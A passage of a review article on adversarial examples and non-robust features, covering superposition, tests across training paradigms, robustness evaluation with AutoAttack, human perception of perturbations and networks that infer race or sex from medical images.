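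Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used another measure and got a different result. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, they calculated how evenly a network's activity is spread over the dictionary. If it is spread equally over 500 entries, for example, the network has 500 "effective features". Adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust. This happened on simple tasks when the network had capacity to spare, but on harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number fell. The pattern held for several network designs, including ResNet-18. So, at least by this measure, more superposition does not always make a network more vulnerable.

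Stevinson and colleagues examined the last layer of vision transformers, where each class has a known direction. They forced these directions to overlap by inserting a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Ordinary training can have a similar effect without the added layer. When the researchers increased weight decay, a common method that keeps a network's parameters small, the network used fewer dimensions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

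But predicting an attack's side effects does not explain why it succeeds. In the same work, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under an L∞ attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues used these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. Removing the forced overlap at the last layer also left the network almost as vulnerable as before. If superposition is the main cause in these networks, most of the vulnerability must come from earlier layers, where the features are unknown.

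### In the data or in the network?

In the 2019 account, the data determine whether a pattern is useful and fragile, while in the superposition account, fragility also depends on how the network stores the pattern. Stevinson and colleagues note that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one that does not. The data still influence the arrangement, because features that often occur together tend to take directions that reduce interference between them. Networks trained on the same images from different starting parameters developed similar overlaps between classes, but when the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, the order of the class directions varied from run to run.

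Interference could also explain how Goh's mixtures arise inside the network. The reading for feature j combines a signal that may be robust and predictive with small contributions from features that may be irrelevant to the class. These contributions stay small on ordinary images, but under attack they can determine the network's answer. The shifted-target result therefore limits the superposition account too, because training on an attack's images would not help a new network recognize real photographs if the attack changed only irrelevant features. Gorton and Lewis suggested that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which would explain the result, but they did not test this. A single perturbation can also contain both a predictive pattern and interference, as in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues.

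Both the data and the network therefore contribute, but how much each contributes is unknown. Measuring this would require changing the amount of superposition in a trained image classifier without changing its size or accuracy, and then attacking it. Gorton and Lewis had no method for this in 2025. In September 2026, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still listed as an open question whether reducing overlap in a network of fixed size can improve its robustness while preserving its performance.

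## Are non-robust features real features of the images?

Under the 2019 definition, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argued that this standard is too low. It compared non-robust features to backdoors. A backdoor is a meaningless pattern, such as a small square in one corner, that an attacker adds to the training images of one class. A network will learn to predict the class from the square, even though it has nothing to do with the class. The paper proposed that a feature is truly useful only if several different kinds of training can use it.

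The comparison is imperfect because a backdoor pattern predicts the class only in images that someone has tampered with, while the patterns in the relabelling experiments predict the class in ordinary photographs. Still, a pattern could be predictive but useful to only one kind of training.

### The same images, four kinds of training

Li and colleagues compared four training methods:

- Supervised learning trains a network to predict the labels that people have given to images.
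- Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for different images.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that the training program has added to an image.

Contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models are self-supervised, which means that they learn from images without labels. To test what such a network had learned, Li's group trained a linear classifier on its features, this time with labels, and measured the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Some methods do better than others even on ordinary training images, so they divided each result by the accuracy of the same method after ordinary training:

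relative usefulness = U(g, T) / U(T).

U(g, T) is the accuracy of method T after training on images that contain only the features g, and U(T) is its accuracy after training on the original photographs. A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the four methods.

The group made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, by rebuilding images from the features of supervised networks. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they kept the changes to the non-robust images within an L2 norm of 0.5.

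| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, the paper reports overall scores of 0.672 and 0.134, but the lowest entries in its rows are 0.691 and 0.074. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that help one kind of training but carry little information for the others.

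Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well among three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture. These results suggest that the 2019 explanation of transfer, that different networks learn similar non-robust features, applies mainly to networks with the same kind of training.

### What the low scores measure

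The low scores are still better than guessing. Li and colleagues report 78.5% accuracy for an ordinary contrastive network on CIFAR-10, so a ratio of 0.433 corresponds to about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. Guessing gives 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, so even a ratio of 0.074 is better than guessing for any method that normally scores above 7%. The self-supervised networks therefore responded to some of the patterns, although leaked robust features may account for part of this.

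The scores also depend on how the group trained the linear classifier. Each non-robust image is a photograph of a randomly chosen object with a faint perturbation, and self-supervised training ignores its label. A contrastive network should therefore learn nearly the same things from these images as from ordinary photographs, including how to represent visible cats and dogs. But the group trained the linear classifier on the same relabelled images, where only the perturbation predicts the label. The classifier could do well only if the network's features happened to encode the perturbations.

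Self-supervised training does little to make a network learn non-robust features. A perturbation of this size makes up well under 1% of the squared variation in a typical picture, so reproducing it hardly helps a network that fills in missing parts or removes noise. Contrastive training randomly crops and recolours images, which may hide such patterns. Supervised training does reward a network for finding them, because they help predict the labels. The test shows that networks trained without labels mostly ignore these patterns, but the patterns could still be present in photographs of real cats.

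Requiring every method to succeed also makes the definition very strict. If a contrastive method recolours its training images heavily enough, its network will learn to ignore colour. Under this definition, colour would not count as a truly useful feature for recognizing ripe bananas.

The non-robust sets in the first table all came from supervised networks, which gave supervised learning an advantage. Li and colleagues therefore also extracted non-robust features from each kind of self-supervised network and repeated the test. The table below shows accuracy on ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 10%.

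| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 22.2% | 41.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Masked-image network | 14.1% | 9.3% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Diffusion model | 12.5% | 9.9% | 18.3% | 39.4% |

Each self-supervised method did best with features from its own kind of network. The same was true when the group started from random noise instead of photographs, although contrastive learning then did almost as well with masked-image features (21.7%) as masked image modelling did (22.2%). According to *Natural Jammers*, Li found that non-robust features are shortcuts that are useful only under supervised objectives. The second table suggests instead that each training method has its own non-robust features, which predict the class to some extent even when the network learned them without labels.

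The methods' features overlap somewhat. In the table, masked image modelling and diffusion, which both reconstruct pixels, learned more from each other's features than contrastive learning did from either. Some of this overlap may be leakage, because the attack made these networks reconstruct a target picture, and the perturbation could contain a faint copy of that picture.

Transfer also depends on how similar the attack's goal is to the task. Attacks that raised the contrastive loss reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on a contrastive network only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Removing two parts of the attack specific to contrastive training lowered accuracy to 59.8%. An attack that moved the network's features as far as possible from their original values lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accepted that the distinction between training methods is "not absolute".

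Other work confirms that self-supervised networks have fragile features. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, found that contrastive networks were more sensitive to perturbations than supervised ones. They attributed this to training that treats two photographs of the same kind of object as a mismatched pair, and they closed up to 68% of the gap. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that a network's vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicts its vulnerability when researchers reuse its features for other tasks. Even MoCoV3, a relatively robust contrastive method, had performance drops under attack of 54% on ImageNet and 56% on the other tasks.

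### Is the robust set robust?

Li's group also doubted that Ilyas and colleagues' robust set contains robust features. In 2019, a network trained on that set without adversarial training withstood PGD on nearly half the test images at the smaller attack budget. But PGD follows the gradient, so it can fail when the gradient gives no useful direction, even if adversarial examples exist nearby.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, had already tested this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, some of which do not use gradients. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, trained four smaller networks on the rebuilt images, and attacked those networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

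| Network | Unmodified test images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 51.6% | 25.6% | 0.0% |
| VGG11 | 61.6% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| ResNet20 | 66.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Tsilivis and colleagues traced the difference to overconfidence. PGD usually changes an image to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1. For any other class's score, it is that class's probability. When p is almost 1, all these derivatives are almost 0, so they give PGD very little information about how to change the image. The simple network kept 52.2% accuracy under the AutoAttack component that uses this loss, but each of the other three components reduced its accuracy below 0.1%.

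They had found the same problem in their own training sets, whose images they had adjusted directly to make networks trained on them robust. A simple network trained on one such set scored 67.0% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. A network of the same design with adversarial training scored 31.5% under PGD and 26.2% under AutoAttack.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers train the network. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured 15.7% accuracy under PGD and 3.7% under AutoAttack for a network trained on a robust set. They also reported higher AutoAttack accuracy for this kind of network, 8.2% when it trained on the rebuilt images unaltered and 19.5% when it trained on them with random flips and crops. The 19.5% figure is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues did not use such flips and crops, so their near-zero results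 may exaggerate the problem. However, none of the self-supervised networks that Li's group trained on robust sets kept even 3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

In the 2026 replication by Crawford and colleagues, PGD alone reduced the network's accuracy to 2.0% at 8/255, so overconfidence cannot explain the failure there. The 42.2% accuracy they measured at 3/255 could still be too high, because they used only PGD there too.

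### Why robustness disappears

Li and colleagues concluded that robust features are not enough to make a network robust, because the network can add its own weaknesses. They also wrote that there is no evidence so far that robust features exist in real-world datasets, or at least that anyone can extract them. Adversarially trained networks are evidence that such features do exist. The score such a network gives to "cat" is a function of the image, and it often remains correct under attack. For example, one of Tsilivis and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 35.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. By the 2019 definition, such scores can be robust features, even if a network trained on a rebuilt dataset does not learn them.

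Crawford and colleagues tested whether the robust set fails because it does not protect against faults specific to one network. They used their ensemble measure to find the share of successful attacks that had little effect on retrained copies of the network. For networks trained on the robust set, the share was 40.3% at an attack budget of 3/255, 30.9% at 5/255 and 9.6% at 8/255. About nine in ten successful attacks at the largest budget therefore also affected the copies. They concluded that the new network had learned non-robust features again, even though its training images were made from a robust network's features.

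As a further check, the researchers applied the robust-set procedure to the new network to make a second set of images from its features. These images mostly resembled the photographs they started from, as in the non-robust set, and did not look like the classes in their new labels.

Crawford's group explained this with Springer and colleagues' idea that large, robust patterns contain small, fragile ones. An image rebuilt to show a cat's face also contains the fine texture of its nose. Standard training can lead the network to use that texture, and the images cannot ensure that it uses the whole face instead. In this account, whether a feature is robust depends partly on how the network computes it.

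This explanation fits the results better than the idea that the data contain no robust features, but the evidence has gaps. Retrained copies can share faults, and the check on the second set of images relied on visual comparison. Faults specific to one network may still contribute. At 5/255, 30.9% of attacks had little effect on the copies, about twice the 14.5% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. At 8/255, the shares were 9.6% and 0.2%.

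Engstrom and colleagues used the robust set to argue that standard training on the right data need not produce a vulnerable network. The later tests weaken that argument, but they do not affect the relabelling experiments, which did not use the robust set.

### Signal, noise and artifacts

Whether a predictive pattern is "real" is partly a philosophical question. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argued against sorting non-robust features into only signal and noise, because they may also be artifacts, which are patterns that arise from the way a camera, an algorithm or a brain processes its input. Unlike random noise, an artifact can be useful for prediction, but it may not be a property of the thing being studied.

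A lens flare, for example, gives information about the position and brightness of a light source, but its shape also depends on the lens. Someone who knows how flares arise can use that information, but others might mistake the flare for an object in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shape in his vision perfectly predicted that he was cycling there on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

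His third example comes from mathematics. When a sum of waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, it overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives a misleading value for the signal near it.

Buckner connects these cases to the problem of induction, which is how to justify expecting past patterns to continue. Nelson Goodman illustrated it with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet we expect only the first pattern to continue. Goodman could not find a formal rule that favoured "green", and concluded that we prefer it because it is established in our language and reasoning. W. V. Quine added that evolution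 had shaped people to notice properties that were useful to their ancestors.

Buckner points out that Quine's answer gives us some reason to trust the patterns that seem natural to us, but no reason to reject all others. Quine expected mature sciences to move beyond our innate sense of similarity. A non-robust feature that keeps predicting correctly might therefore be a good basis for induction, even if people cannot recognize it. Similarly, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

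Goodman's puzzle also shows why good results on test photographs do not settle the question. Emeralds found before time t fit both "green" and "grue". Similarly, we cannot use test photographs from the same collection to tell whether a pattern comes from cats or from the way people chose, photographed and compressed the pictures. Networks trained on the relabelled sets also did well on CIFAR-10.1, but Recht and colleagues drew that test set from the same larger pool of web images as CIFAR-10.

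Buckner proposes identifying artifacts by first classifying useful non-robust features and finding out how each type arises. Goh's two constructions are a start on that classification. A sum of many weak but predictive patterns may be worth keeping, while a robust pattern mixed with a useless one has little value because the robust pattern can replace the mixture.

He also suggests triangulation, in which researchers study the same question with several methods and place more trust in a result that all of them produce. The test by Li and colleagues is similar. A pattern that appears with several independent methods is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. A negative result is harder to interpret, because when a pattern appears with only one method, the others may be unable to detect it, as most people are with the birds' plumage. Buckner warned that triangulation is difficult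 until researchers know which aspects of a training method produce which features.

Finally, Buckner suggests intervening. Medicine that stops the migraine removes the jagged shape but leaves the forest unchanged, which shows that the shape is not part of the forest. For photographs, researchers could change the animal's fur while keeping the camera and file compression the same, then do the reverse, and see which change alters the non-robust pattern. Buckner argues that even then, whether something counts as an artifact depends on the purpose. A pattern left by a particular camera would be an artifact to someone identifying cats, but the signal to someone trying to identify the camera.

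## Can people perceive these patterns at all?

Ilyas and colleagues called the patterns in their relabelled images "imperceptible" and the images themselves "nearly indistinguishable from the originals". They pointed to sample pictures as evidence and did not test the claim on people. Later work often treats it as part of the definition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* describes non-robust features as "human-imperceptible", and Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean that people cannot recognize the feature. The word "imperceptible" can stand for three different claims:

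- **Detection:** people cannot tell that someone has changed the image.
- **Influence:** the change does not affect how people judge the image.
- **Identification:** people cannot say which class the pattern belongs to, even if they can see it.

Noticing a pattern, using it to tell what an image shows, and being influenced by it are separate things. People can easily see film grain, but it doesn't help them tell what a photograph shows. A change too faint to notice might still alter a close decision.

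The size of the change also matters, and it varies widely between studies. The L2 budgets in the relabelling experiments, if spread evenly over the image, allow each colour value to change by only about 2 units on a scale from 0 to 255. Most experiments on people used larger changes.

### Noticing a change

People can't see some perturbations simply because screens don't display them. In a famous example from 2014, faint noise makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that such noise is often too weak to alter any pixel on a monitor, so a person looking at the screen sees the original picture even though the network receives the exact altered values.

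People notice some altered images when the changes are larger. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on models that answer questions about images. Participants saw 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They caught 42% of the perturbed pictures when the budget was 16 units and 27.4% when it was 8. These detection rates alone don't measure how well people could tell the two kinds apart, because someone who answered "perturbed" at random 27.4% of the time would catch the same share. Participants also mislabelled more of the clean pictures at 8 units, so they may have been doing little better than guessing at that budget, although they knew what to look for.

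### Small effects on judgment

The first careful test of whether these patterns influence people used changes that people could see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns to cut visual processing short. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations, of up to 32 units, came from an attack on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the eye's blurring.

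In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on the originals. The error rate was also 4 to 9 percentage points higher than on control pictures, in which the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" by up to 40 units and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than the 50% expected by chance.

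Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the perturbed pictures fool people who have little time. But when Veerabadran's group repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, 50 people still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The group accepted that some of the original effect might come from perturbations hiding useful parts of the animal.

Their own main experiments avoided both large changes and short viewing times. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two versions of one photograph, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Both versions showed the same object, so the object itself could not decide the answer. The experiments differed in what people compared:

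1. One version of a cat photograph, for example, had a perturbation that made networks more confident it was a cat, and the other had one that made them less confident. Sharpening or blurring might explain a preference here.
2. A photograph of something else had a perturbation toward "cat" in one version and the mirror image of that perturbation in the other. People might simply choose the more distorted version, although a control experiment indicated that they did not.
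3. The two versions had perturbations toward different classes, such as "sheep" and "chair". Participants were asked about sheep in some blocks of trials and chairs in others. Their answers changed with the question, which a general preference for one version cannot explain.

In all three experiments, people favoured the version the networks favoured, choosing it on average roughly 4 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 6 points more often in the others. Even a perturbation budget of 2 units had a reliable effect. At this budget in the third experiment, people chose the attacker's class 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Assuming both guessed whenever the perturbation did not determine their answer, it determined about 4% of people's answers and about 71% of the network's.

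Small perturbations therefore do influence people, but only slightly. It is unclear whether people were responding to non-robust features. The attack used six networks and favoured perturbations that still worked after rotation, resizing and shifting. This removes many faults specific to one network and may favour patterns that people can use. Faint robust features could also leak into the perturbations, as they could in the random-target set. In another experiment, people preferred perturbations from networks that rely more on shape, and those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

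### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects with perturbations made using adversarially trained networks. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal classes, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The L2 budget went up to 30 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, an average change of about 20 out of 255 per colour value. Random noise of this size does not stop people recognizing the object, and the L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

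At the full budget, an attack designed only to cause errors led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time. Blending in a real photograph of the target class within the same budget had no such effect.

Perturbations from a standard network had no targeted effect on people, even at this budget. This need not conflict with the results of Veerabadran and colleagues. When people choose among nine classes, they nearly always pick the animal they see, so a bias of a few points between two almost identical pictures could easily go unnoticed.

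We can learn little from Gaziv's result about the patterns in the relabelled sets, because the budget was ten times what Ilyas and colleagues used on Restricted ImageNet, and attacks on adversarially trained networks produce few non-robust patterns. The result does show that limiting the size of a change does not guarantee that people's judgments stay the same. Some of the features people rely on are non-robust at a budget of 30 under the 2019 definition.

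On small images, adversarial attacks may affect human perception even at a standard budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that L∞ attacks of 8/255 on one robust model "not infrequently affected human perception in similar ways". The researchers based this on their own impression of the images and did not test participants, but it agrees with the small study by Bartoldson's group.

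Robust networks are an imperfect guide to human vision, however. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers without a time limit. Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks, so the four scores had to average about 50%.

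Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Attacks on robust networks could therefore miss small changes that would affect people, and Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

### Guessing what the machine saw

In most of their eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had given a picture a surprising label and asked them to guess the label. Each experiment had 200 participants, except one with 400, and the pictures stayed on the screen until the participants answered. Some of the pictures were abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently classified as an object. Others were digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, or 3D objects with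 a misleading texture.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance, which was 81% to 98% depending on the experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this says little about how often people agreed with the machine. With 48 possible labels, two matches in 48 pictures put a participant above chance, and by this measure even blindfolded participants would show about 45% agreement. They calculated the average agreement instead:

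| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 2 labels | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance, but often by using broad clues such as colour. Dujmović and colleagues asked 200 people to choose one of four labels for each of ten of the abstract patterns, so chance was 25%. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels also suited the picture. For example, the other options for an orange curve that the network called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

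In another experiment, they started from random pixels and used gradients to change them until a network was more than 99% confident of a class. These pictures had no photograph behind them, so the whole pattern was visible. Two hundred people saw three of the pictures at a time, beside photographs of a class, and tried to pick the picture the network had assigned to that class. The participants performed at chance, 33.3%, and did not do reliably better on any single picture.

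None of these pictures closely resembles the relabelled images, in which a faint perturbation covers a photograph. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture. The gradient-made static was produced by the most similar method, but Dujmović and colleagues did not test whether it contains anything that predicts the class. The static may work only because of faults in the network, in which case people had nothing to identify.

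### What "imperceptible" depends on

The budget strongly affects whether people detect a perturbation, but the arrangement of the changes also matters. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports a second test in which ten people saw 40 pictures, perturbed by four attacks with the same budget of 16 units, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures made by one attack and only about 30% of those made by two others.

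Viewing conditions can matter too. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) showed 12 people photographs and images rebuilt from noise to match a network's features. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, at different distances from where the person was looking. When the features came from a robust network, the rebuilt images became harder to tell from photographs the further out they appeared, until people were close to guessing. Images rebuilt from a standard network's features were easy to tell from photographs at every distance. Viewing time seems to matter less for large changes, since the disruption Gaziv and colleagues measured was about the same at 100 and 800 milliseconds.

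It is harder to say why people fail to identify a pattern. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people may be unable to decipher faint noise because of the limits of the eye, rather than the way they recognize objects. This fits the high-frequency pictures of Yin and colleagues, which look plain grey until someone amplifies the contrast. But Elsayed and colleagues note that the panda perturbation has no structure that people recognize even when magnified. Dujmović and colleagues add that networks also make mistakes after changes of colour or pose, which people see clearly and ignore.

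Observers also differ from one another, and they may improve with practice. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that adjusting a model to one person's answers made it about 2% more accurate at predicting their answers. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with coloured static, participants' accuracy rose over the eight trials. They may have been learning, or they may have ruled out pictures they had already used, since all eight stayed in view.

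The networks in the relabelling experiments had a large advantage over all these participants, because they trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples of the patterns. None of the studies gave people comparable training or tested them on the relabelled images. A closer comparison would be to amplify the perturbations in those images until people could see them, teach people the labels, and test them on new examples. The existing evidence suggests that untrained people recognize few of these patterns, but it does not rule out that people could learn to.

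## Where else do models use patterns people do not recognize?

Networks can learn patterns that people miss even when nobody has attacked the data, as they have with ordinary X-rays, photographs of the eye and pictures from the web. The labels in these cases are correct and no earlier network helped make the images, so Wallace's objection about copying does not apply. Two cases from language models are closer to the relabelling experiments, because a model helped produce the training text.

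### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race, and when they try to identify it, they do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to identify race from medical images. They used patients' self-reported race as the labels, and they treat it as a social category rather than a biological one. Their main data were three collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University, each with more than 220,000 images.

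AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the networks identified race. For a given racial group, it is the probability that the network ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Depending on the group and the collection, the networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from a different one.

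Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a visible cue that could explain this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together at most 0.65. The networks did about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease as on everyone else, and they still did well after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to hide differences in bone density. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which might explain some of the drop, but differences in disease might explain some of it too.

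The signal was also hard to remove:

- When only fine detail remained, networks kept scoring well even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.
- When only coarse structure remained, scores held up until the images were badly degraded.
- At a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, networks still did better than chance.
- Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.
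- In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole.

The result for fine detail resembles that of Yin and colleagues, whose networks recognized ImageNet categories in pictures that looked plain grey. But the networks Gichoya's group studied could also predict race from the coarse structure, and the group could not say which features they were using.

### The body or the recording?

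A network might recognize race from the patient's body or from the way hospital staff made the image. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed all shapes from 298,827 X-rays by keeping only the percentage of pixels at each grey level. From these percentages, their best model separated Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. They also trained a network on whole images from one scanner model, with voltage and exposure held within narrow limits. It reached an AUC of 0.99, so differences in those settings are not necessary for recognizing race.

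Other aspects of the recording do seem to matter. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that a 2024 study by Lotter found that technical parameters, such as the direction from which the X-ray is taken, are major contributors to a network's ability to identify race. This is compatible with Burns and colleagues' result if race leaves several traces in an X-ray and a network can use another when one is missing.

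In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attributed race prediction largely to causes outside the body. They took X-rays that a network had confidently classified as showing White or Asian patients and used other AI models to describe how the two groups differed. Many of the differences concerned medical procedures, such as the position of a breathing tube. However, their system can report only differences it can put into words, so it would miss a pattern that has no name. On test cases with known answers, its first suggestion was right 47% of the time.

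The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks at one hospital system and tested them at another, where the AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. They then built training sets in which race was linked to age or sex to varying degrees. At the extreme, for example, every White patient was male and every other patient was female. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 across these training sets, and with the strongest link it approached the AUC for age or sex. Linking race to age or sex in the same way made little difference to predictions of age and sex. The networks had apparently learned to predict race by recognizing age or sex.

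We can't assume that the same shortcut explains the chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and build together predicted race poorly. The source may also differ between kinds of image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI scans, found that networks still recognized race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images. The networks responded most strongly to fat under the patient's skin and to image artefacts from the recording.

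Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, extended the search to 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 25 organs. The average AUC was 0.83 for predicting sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. Race was easiest to predict from skin, where pigment is a plausible cue. One New York health system stained and scanned all the slides centrally, which should reduce differences in staining and scanning. But Chen and colleagues warn that predicting a trait is not enough to show where the signal comes from.

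The fact that networks can be trained to recognize race from X-rays does not show that a diagnostic model uses race. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks only to diagnose disease, then tested how well a simple classifier could predict race from the networks' features. The AUC was 0.64, far below the scores of networks trained to recognize race. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital and hardly affected diagnosis. Models built for many tasks can retain more information about race. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) measured an AUC of 0.78 for one such model, RAD-DINO. Similarly, the relabelling experiments show that a network can use non-robust features, but not that it does.

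### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. *Learning from small data* (Berk and colleagues) gives sex as an example of an attribute that people had thought these photographs did not reveal. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network that identified sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). That paper also cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

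In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot and colleagues trained a network on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and reported an AUC of 0.93. The network was right 86.5% of the time on new photographs from that study and 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from an eye clinic.

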